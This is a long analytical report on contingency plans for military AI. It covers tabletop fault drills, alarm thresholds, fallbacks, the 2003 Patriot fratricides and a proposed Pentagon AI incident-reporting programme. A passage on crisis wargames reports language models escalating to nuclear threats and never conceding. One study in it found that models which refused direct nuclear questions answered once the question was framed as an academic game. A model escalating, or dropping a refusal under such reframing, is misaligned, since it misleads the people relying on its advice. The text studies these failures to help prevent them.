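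In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator has to tell the participants that something is wrong, so the exercise cannot show whether they would have noticed it themselves. A commander can also promise to "switch to manual" without finding out whether the staff still know how.

Some published tabletop exercises on military AI had purposes other than rehearsing a breakdown. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise about an enemy's AI-driven cyberattacks. The Army wanted to adopt AI faster, and the head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points for reflection and improvement, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, used a tabletop to compare priorities for buying and assuring military AI across regions, as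 it records in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026).

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* is closer to a rehearsal. The Washington think tank worked with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist on a workshop and scenario exercises about how adversaries might attack military AI. It concluded that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for human error and miscalculation. The exercises are useful for choosing scenarios, but the project did not set out to measure how quickly a staff recovers from a breakdown.

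### A worked exercise: old images and a weak link

Suppose a brigade uses a decision-support system that labels vehicles in drone images. A cell of eight people reviews the labels and needs at least ten minutes to approve a strike after a new label appears. For the exercise, the cell works with simulated images, and its approvals do not lead to real strikes.

The hidden fault is that when a weak link stops new images from arriving, the aid keeps analysing the last ones it received. The screen shows when the aid produced each label, not when the drone took the image, so every label looks new. The stated confidence stays at 94% because the old image is as clear as before.

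The organisers also have to keep simulated data away from real operations. On November 9, 1979, someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and American air-defence aircraft took off. Built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* cites the incident because AI tools could now summarise an exercise report, drop its label and pass it on as fact. Its suggested remedies include labels that stay attached to the data and exercise logins that expire.

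Only the controller and the observers see this script.

| Minute | What the controller does | What the cell can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Runs the simulation normally | Correct labels and a green link light |
| 30 | Slows the link | An amber light, with labels still correct |
| 35 | Stops new images, moves a rocket launcher away and parks a farm truck in its place | "Rocket launcher, 94%", with the current time |
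| 37 | Has a forward observer radio in the launcher's new position | A report that puts the launcher a kilometre away |
| 40 | Reports heavy rain over the area | Dry roads in every image |
| 45 | Waits | The earliest point at which the cell could approve the strike |
| 65 | Reveals the fault if the cell is still using the aid | An order to continue by hand |

The observers take four measurements. The last column gives the results of an imaginary run.

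| Measure | How observers take it | Pass mark | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From minute 35 until someone says or logs that the labels may be old | 6 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Time to stop | From that remark until the cell no longer uses the labels | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Wrong actions before stopping | Number of strikes approved on the basis of an old label | 0 | 1 |
| Time to resume by hand | From the stop until the cell approves a correct target without the aid | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |

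The first two pass marks are based on the ten-minute review. A cell that notices within six minutes and stops within two will catch the mistake with two minutes to spare. The 30-minute limit is how long this brigade could manage without new targets, a figure its contingency plan should contain. The organisers give the pass marks to someone outside the brigade before the first run, so nobody can relax them afterwards.

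The cell in the example fails because it noticed the problem at minute 46, a minute after approving a strike on the farm truck. It stopped quickly and worked well by hand, so more practice at stopping would not have helped. The brigade should ask for a screen that shows when the drone took each picture, and then repeat the exercise with different vehicles and clues.

A cell that abandoned the aid whenever the link light turned amber would pass on all four measures, but it would get little use from the aid in a war with constant jamming. Each cell should therefore also complete one session with a slow link and fresh images and one with no fault, in random order. Pausing to check is reasonable in these sessions, but the organisers should limit how long a cell can go without using the aid, perhaps to five minutes.

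The three sessions would take a full day for the eight staff, three observers and a controller, or 12 person-days per cell. One cell's result is weak evidence about the others. Even if ten cells all passed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, based on the formula for clean trials.

The cell can fall back on working by hand only if it has information that doesn't travel over the weak link. Zhou and colleagues found the same with their software agents. Teams that passed information along a single chain completed about 3% of tasks under faults, while teams with an extra direct route to the final decision-maker completed 53%. Switching models rescued far fewer runs than adding the route. The extra information didn't help when the same fault affected every route, so the brigade should check whether its radio reports and images share a relay.

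### Language models in crisis wargames

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary states to see how they handle a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early study in which five models each controlled eight such states. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises, totalling 329 turns. At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Eight of the available moves were concessions or surrender, but no model ever chose even a minimal concession.

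Payne's games also included a form of fault injection. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. Gemini chose all-out war once on purpose. The equivalent fault in a military staff would be an order that went out stronger than the commander intended, and a tabletop exercise could easily include it.

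Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The percentages are also rough because there were only 21 games.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for one model to 23% for another. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea.

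All five answers agreed on just 43% of the escalation questions, even though only the order of the options changed between runs. If a staff asks a model once and gets a confident recommendation, that may therefore be one of several answers the model could have given. Asking five times would be an easy precaution.

Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game where only the language changed. It reports that several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but those models all took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A wargame can therefore produce recommendations that a model would refuse to give a real user.

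These experiments are weak evidence of how often a deployed system would recommend escalation. They tested general-purpose models without military data, the software that would surround a deployed model, or staff who could reject its advice, and developers have since released newer models. The experiments are mainly useful for showing what a rehearsal should vary. A test of a command's own system should repeat each question, change the wording and the country, and include a deadline. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly recommend stress tests in simulated "military ranges" that include time pressure and a risk of escalation.

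### When several systems fail together

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Responsible?*, surveyed research on generative AI up to December 2025 and scored 20 safety benchmarks on how well they covered different risks. Four received partial credit for testing failures of a whole system, and none received full credit. The researchers found that tests for failures involving several interacting autonomous systems were "entirely absent" from current safety suites, and called this the defence sector's largest gap. Their survey covered only public work, so it cannot rule out classified tests.

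Researchers have partly filled the gap since then. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applied chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a running service, to language-model agents. Zhou and colleagues then tested faults in the messages between agents. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 recorded runs from five multi-agent systems, covering ten types of fault, for testing whether a monitor can identify what went wrong and where. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool for injecting faults but still lists coordination faults as future work.

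These studies are about software agents that cooperate on civilian tasks. Armed forces also need to know what happens when their systems react to an enemy's. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* compares this with May 6, 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9% in five minutes. It proposes automatic limits on military AI when fighting escalates too fast, and simulations to test them. Nobody has the authority to impose these limits on both armies, as a stock exchange can pause trading for everyone, so a useful simulation would include an enemy that ignores them. None of the newer test suites seems to cover this case.

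### Failures that nobody imagined

The main objection to all these exercises is that planners can rehearse only the failures they have already imagined. A team that anticipates the problem of outdated images can add the capture time to the screen, but the failure that kills people may be one the team did not anticipate. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* makes a similar complaint about risk registers, which record known risks within a plan that managers have already accepted.

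Organisers can rely less on their own imagination when choosing faults. They can draw faults at random from incident reports, as Iannillo and colleagues did, although reports leave out the failures that nobody noticed. They can also automate the search for faults with fuzzing, which feeds a program many varied inputs to provoke unexpected behaviour. *FLARE* (2026) adapts fuzzing to teams of language-model agents. Organisers can also choose an assumption, such as "the staff can tell how old an image is", and ask an outsider to make it false in any way they like.

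Defenders of exercises reply that exercises train recovery as well as prediction. A cell that has practised stopping and working by hand can do both whether the cause is a weak link, a poisoned model or a supplier that has withdrawn. The experiments by Zhou and colleagues give this some support, because one safeguard helped against two different faults. The extra route between agents raised success by about 67 percentage points when the final evidence went missing and by about 42 when a fault altered it. It made almost no difference when faults occurred before the agents had produced any evidence to send.

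This reply is convincing for obvious failures but, as with contingency plans, much weaker for silent ones. A brigade could test how far the training carries over by having half of its cells rehearse with old images, then giving every cell a fault none has seen, such as labels attached to the wrong vehicles. If the trained cells resume work faster than the others but take just as long to notice the fault, the brigade should keep the exercises for recovery and spend its detection money on better monitors and screens.

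## Writing a contingency plan that can be carried out

A drill can show that a staff has failed only if its plan is specific. Almost any behaviour would satisfy a clause such as "if the targeting aid becomes unreliable, staff will return to manual procedures". The clause does not define "unreliable", name the person who decides, or show whether enough analysts are on duty to do the work by hand.

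### What the plan must contain

For example, a headquarters might use a decision-support system to rank up to 1,000 targets a day. Its contingency plan would need six entries, each specific enough for an outsider to check whether the staff followed it.

| Entry | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts the plan? | Nine errors among 200 checked outputs, or a single school or hospital on the target list |
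| Authority to stop | Who may stop the system at any hour? | The senior analyst on shift, without asking anyone |
| Fallback state | What does the system do then? | It issues no new recommendations, and strikes based on its recent ones wait |
| Means of carrying on | How does the mission continue, and how fast? | Analysts review targets by hand, at 192 a day |
| Notification | Who has to know, and how soon? | Strike units within ten minutes, other users of the same model within an hour |
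| Return to use | What evidence is enough, and who signs? | A known cause, a tested repair, three good days in the background and the chief of operations' signature |

Someone who is always present should have the authority to stop the AI system. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion essay, argues that battalion and brigade commanders need to know in advance when they may disable an AI aid. Otherwise they may hesitate while errors spread, or switch off a useful system in a hurry. Restarting a targeting aid should require a more senior person's signature than stopping it, because a mistaken restart could kill people, which is worse than losing hours to a mistaken stop.

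The staff have to notify people outside the headquarters because others may be running the same model. The essay contrasts this with older air-defence failures, which could stay within one battery. The staff should also copy the system's logs before anyone restarts it, so that investigators can tell whether the model, a sensor or a person went wrong.

### A trigger with numbers

Suppose the aid normally gets 2% of its outputs wrong, and analysts check a random 200 of them each day. They should expect four errors on an average day, but chance will produce more on some days. If the errors are independent, the probability of exactly k errors is

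P(k) = C(200, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(200 − k)

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from 200. Adding up the probabilities for nine or more errors gives about 2%, so an alarm set at nine would sound falsely about seven times a year. If the error rate rises to 6%, the same sum with 0.06 in place of 0.02 gives 85%. The alarm would then catch the problem on the first day about six times out of seven.

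| Alarm sounds at | False alarms at the normal 2% | Catches a rise to 4% | Catches a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 errors | 11% of days | 69% of days | 96% of days |
| 9 errors | 2% | 41% | 85% |
| 11 errors | 0.3% | 18% | 66% |

An alarm set at seven errors would go off falsely about every nine days, and the staff would probably learn to ignore it. Nine is a better threshold for stopping the system, and seven or eight could prompt a check of another 200 outputs the same day. Smaller rises in the error rate take longer to detect, and an alarm set at nine has a 79% chance of detecting a doubling within three days.

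The check has to come before anyone acts on the outputs. If the aid produces 1,000 outputs a day and 6% are wrong, the daily sample will contain about 12 of the 60 errors, and the other 48 will remain in the target list. The checkers also need information that the aid did not use. An analyst who compared the Minab recommendation with the same outdated database would have marked it correct.

Real errors cluster, so false alarms will be more common than the formula predicts. The staff should therefore compare the threshold with several months of actual daily counts. Because a count doesn't reflect how serious each error is, the plan also needs a separate trigger for any single error that could kill many civilians.

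The same calculation can set the condition for returning the aid to service. After the repair, the aid could run in the background for three days while analysts check 200 outputs a day and nobody acts on them. It would pass if it made fewer than nine errors on each day. A healthy system has a 94% chance of passing, and one that still gets 6% of outputs wrong has a 0.3% chance. One that still gets 4% wrong would pass about a fifth of the time, so a longer trial is worthwhile if the staff can manage without the aid.

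### Choosing what to fall back to

Armed forces already order their fallbacks with a scheme called PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency). It is most familiar from communications, where a unit might use a satellite link, then a radio, then a telephone and finally a messenger on foot. Because everyone knows the order, two units that lose the satellite link will both try the radio next.

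The headquarters could write a PACE plan for targeting. The daily capacities below are illustrative.

| Step | Method | Targets a day | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | The usual model, with analysts checking a sample | 1,000 | A fault in the model |
| Alternate | A second model from another supplier | 600 | A fault in the shared network or database |
| Contingency | Analysts working by hand with new imagery | 192 | Too few trained analysts |
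| Emergency | Only targets that a forward observer can see, reported by voice | 15 | Loss of the radio |

A fallback helps only if it does not depend on whatever has failed. Both models in this plan read the same database, so neither would correct an outdated record. If the staff suspect the data, they should skip the second model and work by hand. The plan should state which step each trigger leads to, because moving down the list one step at a time could waste hours.

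#### When stopping is dangerous

The safest fallback for a targeting aid is usually to stop and wait. An aircraft in flight cannot do that, and a supply boat that stops in a busy channel becomes an obstacle. A missile-defence battery that shuts down leaves the people it protects exposed to the next missile.

ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) has proposed a US law that would give a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with an exemption for time-critical defensive systems. ARI also points out that a vehicle that cannot act without its radio link stops working as soon as an enemy jams the link. An enemy who learns that jamming stops every supply boat can easily cut off supplies.

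The fallback therefore has to vary with the situation. The boat might stop in open water, but in a channel it could follow a stored route at low speed to an anchorage. A missile-defence battery could keep firing automatically at tracks too fast and steep to be aircraft, but require an operator's approval for everything else. Each variation needs its own testing, and the system has to detect reliably which situation it is in, so two or three variations are probably better than ten.

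#### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a simple backup controller takes over from a complex one before the complex one can cause harm. The complex controller, which may be a learned model, operates the system as long as it stays within set limits. When a monitor detects that it is about to leave them, a switch hands control to the backup. Engineers can verify the backup, the monitor and the switch thoroughly because all three follow a few fixed rules.

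The switch has to happen while the backup can still prevent the accident. For the boat, whose backup controller only knows how to stop, the monitor needs to act when an obstacle is still at least this far away:

d = vt + v²/(2a) + e

Here v is the boat's speed, t the delay before it starts to brake, a its deceleration and e the possible error in the measured distance. At 5 metres per second, with a one-second delay, a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared and a 5-metre error, the distance is 5 + 25 + 5 = 35 metres. At twice the speed it is 115 metres.

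If the radar detects kayaks reliably only within 80 metres, the backup cannot protect them from a boat travelling at 10 metres per second. The boat would have to stay below about 8 metres per second, even when its learned model is working perfectly. The speed limit is lower still if a kayak is paddling towards the boat. At 5 metres per second, the boat takes 11 seconds to stop, including the delay. A kayak approaching at 2 metres per second covers 22 metres in that time, which increases the switching distance to 57 metres.

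The monitor should also return control only once the danger has clearly passed, because otherwise the boat could switch back and forth every few seconds. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) associates this kind of monitoring with graceful degradation, in which a system loses some abilities and keeps the rest. The method suits boats better than targeting aids, because it needs limits that simple software can check.

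#### What the American directive requires of weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains the main US requirements for weapons that fail safely. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

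Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures and include suitable protection against tampering and cyberattack. Operators must be able to see the system's status, understand which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, and follow clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Before fielding, senior officials check that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in urgent cases.

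The Department of Defense defines failure broadly to include human error, jamming and decoys as well as broken software. It adds that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". This is reasonable for a missile-defence battery, where failing to fire can also kill people, but it leaves officials to decide what level of unintended engagements is acceptable.

The rule about ending an engagement works best when a weapon can measure the limit it is about to break, such as a deadline or a map boundary. It gives little protection when a weapon attacks the wrong object with high confidence but within the permitted time and area. A weapon that has lost its radio link cannot get input from an operator, so its only option is to end the engagement.

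The earlier version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from selecting and engaging new targets by itself if communications failed. The 2023 version drops that sentence, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect. A contingency plan should state the rule explicitly so that a crew that has just lost contact does not have to work it out from a definition.

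The directive excludes unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons, so it does not require a fallback for the supply boat. It probably also excludes targeting aids that only make recommendations.

### Testing a "return to manual" clause

Anyone can test this clause with a short calculation. If a person needs 30 minutes to review a target, 1,000 targets take 500 hours. That is 63 eight-hour shifts, or one day with 21 people on duty at all times.

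A headquarters with 12 analysts available each day has 96 hours of analyst time, enough to review 192 targets. It can arrange to borrow 51 more analysts, or its commander can accept a tempo about 80% lower. If the plan provides for neither, the staff will face pressure to review all 1,000 targets anyway, at less than six minutes each, which is too little time for a real manual review.

The figure of 30 minutes per target is an assumption and may be optimistic. Analysts who have relied on software for a year might need 45 minutes, which raises the total to 94 shifts. They also need breaks, and with six productive hours per shift the total rises to 125 shifts. The 12 analysts could then review only 96 targets a day. The staff should time themselves in a drill and put the measured time in the plan.

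The commander should approve, before the system fails, the lower number of targets that staff will handle without it. A plan that relies on extra analysts should list where they will come from, whether they have the right clearances and how long they will take to arrive. If they are two days away, the lower limit applies for two days. The plan should also rank the kinds of target, probably with threats to friendly troops at the top, because the staff will otherwise have to make that choice during the failure.

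Manual work also produces errors. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The official investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system supplied accurate data showing the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending. A staff that returns to manual work should therefore keep checking a random sample of decisions, now its own instead of the software's.

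### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The fallback that commanders chose after the first loss seems to have contributed to the second one.

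#### The Tornado

Late on March 22, Greenwich time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the software's classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

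Several safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers coded radio challenges, had a fault that the crew did not know about. The most likely cause was a loss of power that produced no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

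The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but they had been trained to fire early and trust the system. US Central Command's investigation concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

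The airmen had a contingency procedure for a broken transponder but could not use it because they had no warning that theirs had failed. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended two measures that would alert crews to such a failure: changing the Tornado's warning system to report every one, and checking each aircraft's transponder after take-off.

#### The order to stand by

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how commanders told Patriot units to put their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades and took part in the Army's later study of the losses. The units stayed in automatic mode, but the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

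On April 2, a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. According to Hawley, the officer directing the fight at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries below were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Using its own seeker, the interceptor searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

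The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), based on a summary from Central Command, gives a different account of this part. Two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, each report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted, whereas Hawley writes that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer. Both can be true, since senior commanders can reject a board's advice.

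The two accounts of the order are harder to reconcile. Only Hawley's mentions the standby order, and he published it 14 years later. If the command centre deliberately ordered a launch, the main failure was that everyone believed the same false track. If Hawley is right, the fallback itself was dangerous, because the step that returned a launcher to use also gave it permission to fire. In both versions, standby delayed the shot but gave the crews no better information about the target.

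Commanders could have switched the batteries to semi-automatic mode, which requires a separate decision for each shot, but Hawley notes that this mode is too slow against ballistic missiles, the main threat. A better fallback might have been to keep automatic fire for a narrower class of tracks and tell every crew, in the same order, that "ready" meant "will fire".

#### Taking Patriot out of the fight

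After the second loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's use, withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units then needed specific permission for each shot, and a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for that. This fallback protected friendly aircraft but left troops exposed to missiles. Hawley writes that it effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

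The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board considered the system's largely automatic operation poorly suited to a sky with so many friendly aircraft, and recommended more operator control.

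Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500, and testers would need roughly 61,500 trials without an error to rule out a rate that low. But two of Patriot's 11 engagements were mistakes, or 18%. A trigger based on errors per shot would have shown how much a crew should doubt the system when it was about to fire, whereas one based on errors per flight would have made it look excellent.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the system's human factors, reports that a series of operational tests had shown before the war that Patriot misclassified aircraft. The crews' training emphasised routine drills and did not include this information. The Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard".

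The Army later added checks to the firing process and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. The problem also extends beyond Patriot. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that it had identified as an anti-ship missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

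Patriot's software in 2003 followed hand-written rules, so the case is weak evidence about how often learned models fail, but it is better evidence about fallbacks. Standby changed the state of the launchers, but the software still made the same decision in the same way. Anyone who writes a fallback should be able to say which part of the failure it removes.

### Losing a supplier or a model

A headquarters can also lose a working system because the supplier goes bankrupt, withdraws a model or falls out with the government, as Anthropic did. The order to stop using Anthropic's products came a day before the campaign against Iran began, and ARI cites reports that Claude was in use inside Maven during the strikes. Moving most of the Pentagon's classified work to other vendors took months, so a plan for losing a supplier has to cover the transition as well as the replacement.

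The plan first needs a backup model that the staff have already tested. The backup should come from a different company and run on different servers, and it needs its own error rate, alarm threshold and list of known weaknesses. Instructions that work for one language model may work badly for another, so the staff should write and test a separate set for the backup.

Testing the second model need not take much extra work. If the analysts already establish the right answers for 200 inputs a day, they can run the second model on the same inputs and collect about 6,000 comparisons a month. They should choose the inputs at random from the incoming images or reports. If they sampled only targets that the first model had flagged, they would never learn whether the second model finds targets that the first one misses.

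A second model may make the same mistakes as the first, since the two companies may have trained on similar data. The staff can use the daily comparisons to measure the overlap. If each model is wrong on 2% of inputs and their errors are unrelated, both should be wrong on about 0.04%, or two or three inputs in 6,000. If both are wrong on 60, the second model is still a good replacement when the first supplier is lost, but it is a poor check on the first model's errors.

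The second requirement is data that the headquarters can take with it, including the labelled examples, the analysts' corrections, the test sets, the logs and the instructions given to the model. All of it should be in a format that other software can read, and the contract should give the government the right to keep and reuse it. Sofia and colleagues recommend clear interfaces between software components so that engineers can develop and check each one separately. Such interfaces would also make it easier to replace a model without rebuilding the system around it.

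A contingency plan should not rely on promised portability until someone has tested it. Once a year, engineers could export everything, load it into the alternative system and have analysts process targets from a past day. The plan should state how long this takes, including repairs to whatever breaks. If it takes three weeks, the headquarters needs another way of working for that time. The government could also negotiate the right to keep running a local copy of the model for that long, although a supplier in a dispute may resist, and nobody would be updating the copy.

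The third requirement is people who can still do the work by hand. Deskilling and early reassignment both threaten that ability. Hawley writes that Army personnel practices moved Patriot operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Simulators help, but they rarely prepare people well for the extreme situations in which someone has to take over.

Regular manual work is probably the least time-consuming way to keep the skill. Each analyst could review two targets a week from the original images and reports, without seeing the software's answer. This would take about an hour per analyst, or about eight shifts a week for all 63. The reviews would also provide current measurements of how long manual work takes and how often people and software disagree. A commander may be tempted to cancel them during a busy campaign, so the plan should set a weekly minimum and require the commander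 to sign for any week that falls below it.

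## Reporting and investigating failures in service

Investigators can reconstruct a targeting aid's failure from its logs only if the system recorded the data they need, so engineers have to choose what it records before it enters service.

### What the log must contain

Suppose the brigade's exercise with the farm truck had been a real strike and the truck's driver had died. The model had correctly labelled an old image "rocket launcher, 94%", the aid's screen did not show the image's age, and an analyst approved the target. An investigator who had only the label and the approval would probably conclude that the model had mistaken the truck for a launcher. To discover what had happened, the investigator would need the image itself and a copy of the screen.

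| Record | What to keep | What investigators could not settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An exact identifier for the model, its settings and its standing instructions | Whether an update caused the error, and who else is running that version |
| Inputs | The images and database entries themselves, with their sources and dates | Whether the model misread good data or correctly read bad data |
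| Outputs | Every label or recommendation, its confidence and the options ranked below it | Whether the right answer was further down the list |
| What the user saw | A copy of the screen, including any warnings | Whether a warning reached anyone |
| What the user did | Who opened, changed, approved or rejected each item, and when | Whether anyone checked the target, and for how long |

The log should contain a copy of each database entry, not just a link to it, because the link will lead to the corrected entry once staff have fixed the mistake. The log should also contain the model's output, because a language model can answer the same question differently the next time, so rerunning it may not reproduce the failure. Investigators will still want to rerun the model, so the contract should require the supplier to keep old versions available.

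Limited storage is rarely a good reason to keep less data. If each recommendation, with its images and screen copy, takes up 50 megabytes, 1,000 a day add up to about 18 terabytes a year, which fits on one large disk. A supply boat has less room, but its recorder could overwrite old video and permanently save the ten minutes before any unexpected stop. The recording needs encryption in case an enemy captures the boat.

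Someone outside the unit should hold a second copy of the log, since the people under investigation might otherwise be able to alter the evidence. Even a complete log can omit relevant facts, such as that an analyst who had an image open for four minutes spent three of them on the telephone.

A unit can test whether its logs are adequate before anything goes wrong. Once a month, an outsider could pick ten past recommendations at random and try to reconstruct each from the log alone. The logs are adequate if the outsider can fill in every row of the table for all ten. The Army's battlefield network would have failed this test in 2025 because the prototype did not record what its users did.

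### Why harmful events are not enough

An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or operates outside its approved limits, such as the supply boat hitting a kayak. A near miss is an event that could easily have led to harm but did not, either by luck or because somebody intervened, as when the sailor ashore stops the boat two metres short of the kayak. A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to an incident or a near miss, whether or not it has done so yet. For example, an engineer might realise that heavy rain blinds both the camera and the radar.

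Armed forces have to investigate deaths, but deaths are too rare to show whether a system is getting worse. Suppose a targeting aid makes ten errors a day, or 300 a month. Analysts catch 99% of them, the other three lead to strikes on the wrong object, and on average one of those strikes kills civilians. Then an update doubles the aid's error rate. The expected number of deadly strikes rises from one a month to two, but if the strikes occur independently, there is a 41% chance of one or none in the next month. Two or more would have occurred in 26% of months even without the update.

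Anyone who counted all the errors would notice much sooner. They would expect to see 20 on the first day after the update, and at the old error rate that many would occur by chance on only about one day in 300.

The full count also helps investigators locate the problem. If tired analysts start catching 98% of errors instead of 99%, the number of deadly strikes doubles, as it did after the update. But the aid still makes 300 errors a month, so investigators know to examine the analysts' workload rather than the model.

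Staff can report only the near misses they notice, and many will not bother to report those. A unit that reports 60 a month may therefore be safer than one that reports five. Reviewers can estimate the true number by checking a random sample of the logs. If they examine 500 of a month's 30,000 recommendations and find ten near misses, there were probably about 600 that month, and a unit that reported 60 caught about 10% of them in its reports. With only ten near misses in the sample, the estimate is rough, but it is much better than assuming that few reports mean few near misses.

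### The reporting programme in the House bill

The National Defense Authorization Act is the annual law that sets US defence policy. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May 2026, would order the Secretary of Defense to set up a department-wide programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A law firm's alert, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), calls the programme the first of its kind and notes that no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents.

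The programme would cover AI in development, testing, procurement, fielding and operation, including software that only advises. An event would count as an incident if an AI system caused unintended harm, operated outside approved limits or seriously degraded performance in real or realistic conditions. Near misses would also count if the system's behaviour could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

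The definition of harm depends on the word "causes". Palantir could argue that Maven did not cause the Minab strike, since it processed the record it received. An outdated database might still qualify as a vulnerability in a "related component" if the official in charge read that phrase broadly. Changing "causes" to "causes or contributes to" would remove most of the doubt.

#### Deadlines and readers

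The subcommittee's text requires "prompt" reporting but sets no specific deadline. The Secretary would choose an official to receive the reports and sort them by whether they need a response locally, from the programme concerned or from the whole department. For department-wide problems, the Secretary would have to require a corrective plan and, before operational use continued, confirmation that any mitigation measures in the plan were in place.

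This is the strongest rule in the text, but it has two gaps. It covers only the measures, "if any", in the plan, so a plan with no measures could satisfy it. The official also decides which problems are department-wide, and could avoid the rule by putting a problem in a lower category. The text does not specify where in the department this official should work, and one from the office that promotes AI adoption would have a conflict of interest.

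Congress's defence committees would get an annual summary from 2027 to 2031, not the individual reports. The summary would be unclassified, but the department could add a classified annex. It would have to include the number of reports, the main trends, the corrective actions and any recommended changes to policy. It would not have to include how often the armed forces used the systems, so the committees could not calculate an error rate. If better reporting raised the number of reports, they might also mistake the increase for worse performance.

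The programme would need a way to get timely access to logs, but the text does not specify what the logs must contain. Other parts of the bill might supply some of the missing records. The House Armed Services Committee's text would create a registry of model versions on the department's shared AI platforms and require updated policies to cover "auditability" for AI that influences the use of force. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme on attributing human authorisation for consequential actions, which could help establish what users did. None of these provisions would create a general duty to keep all five kinds of record.

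#### Where the bill stands

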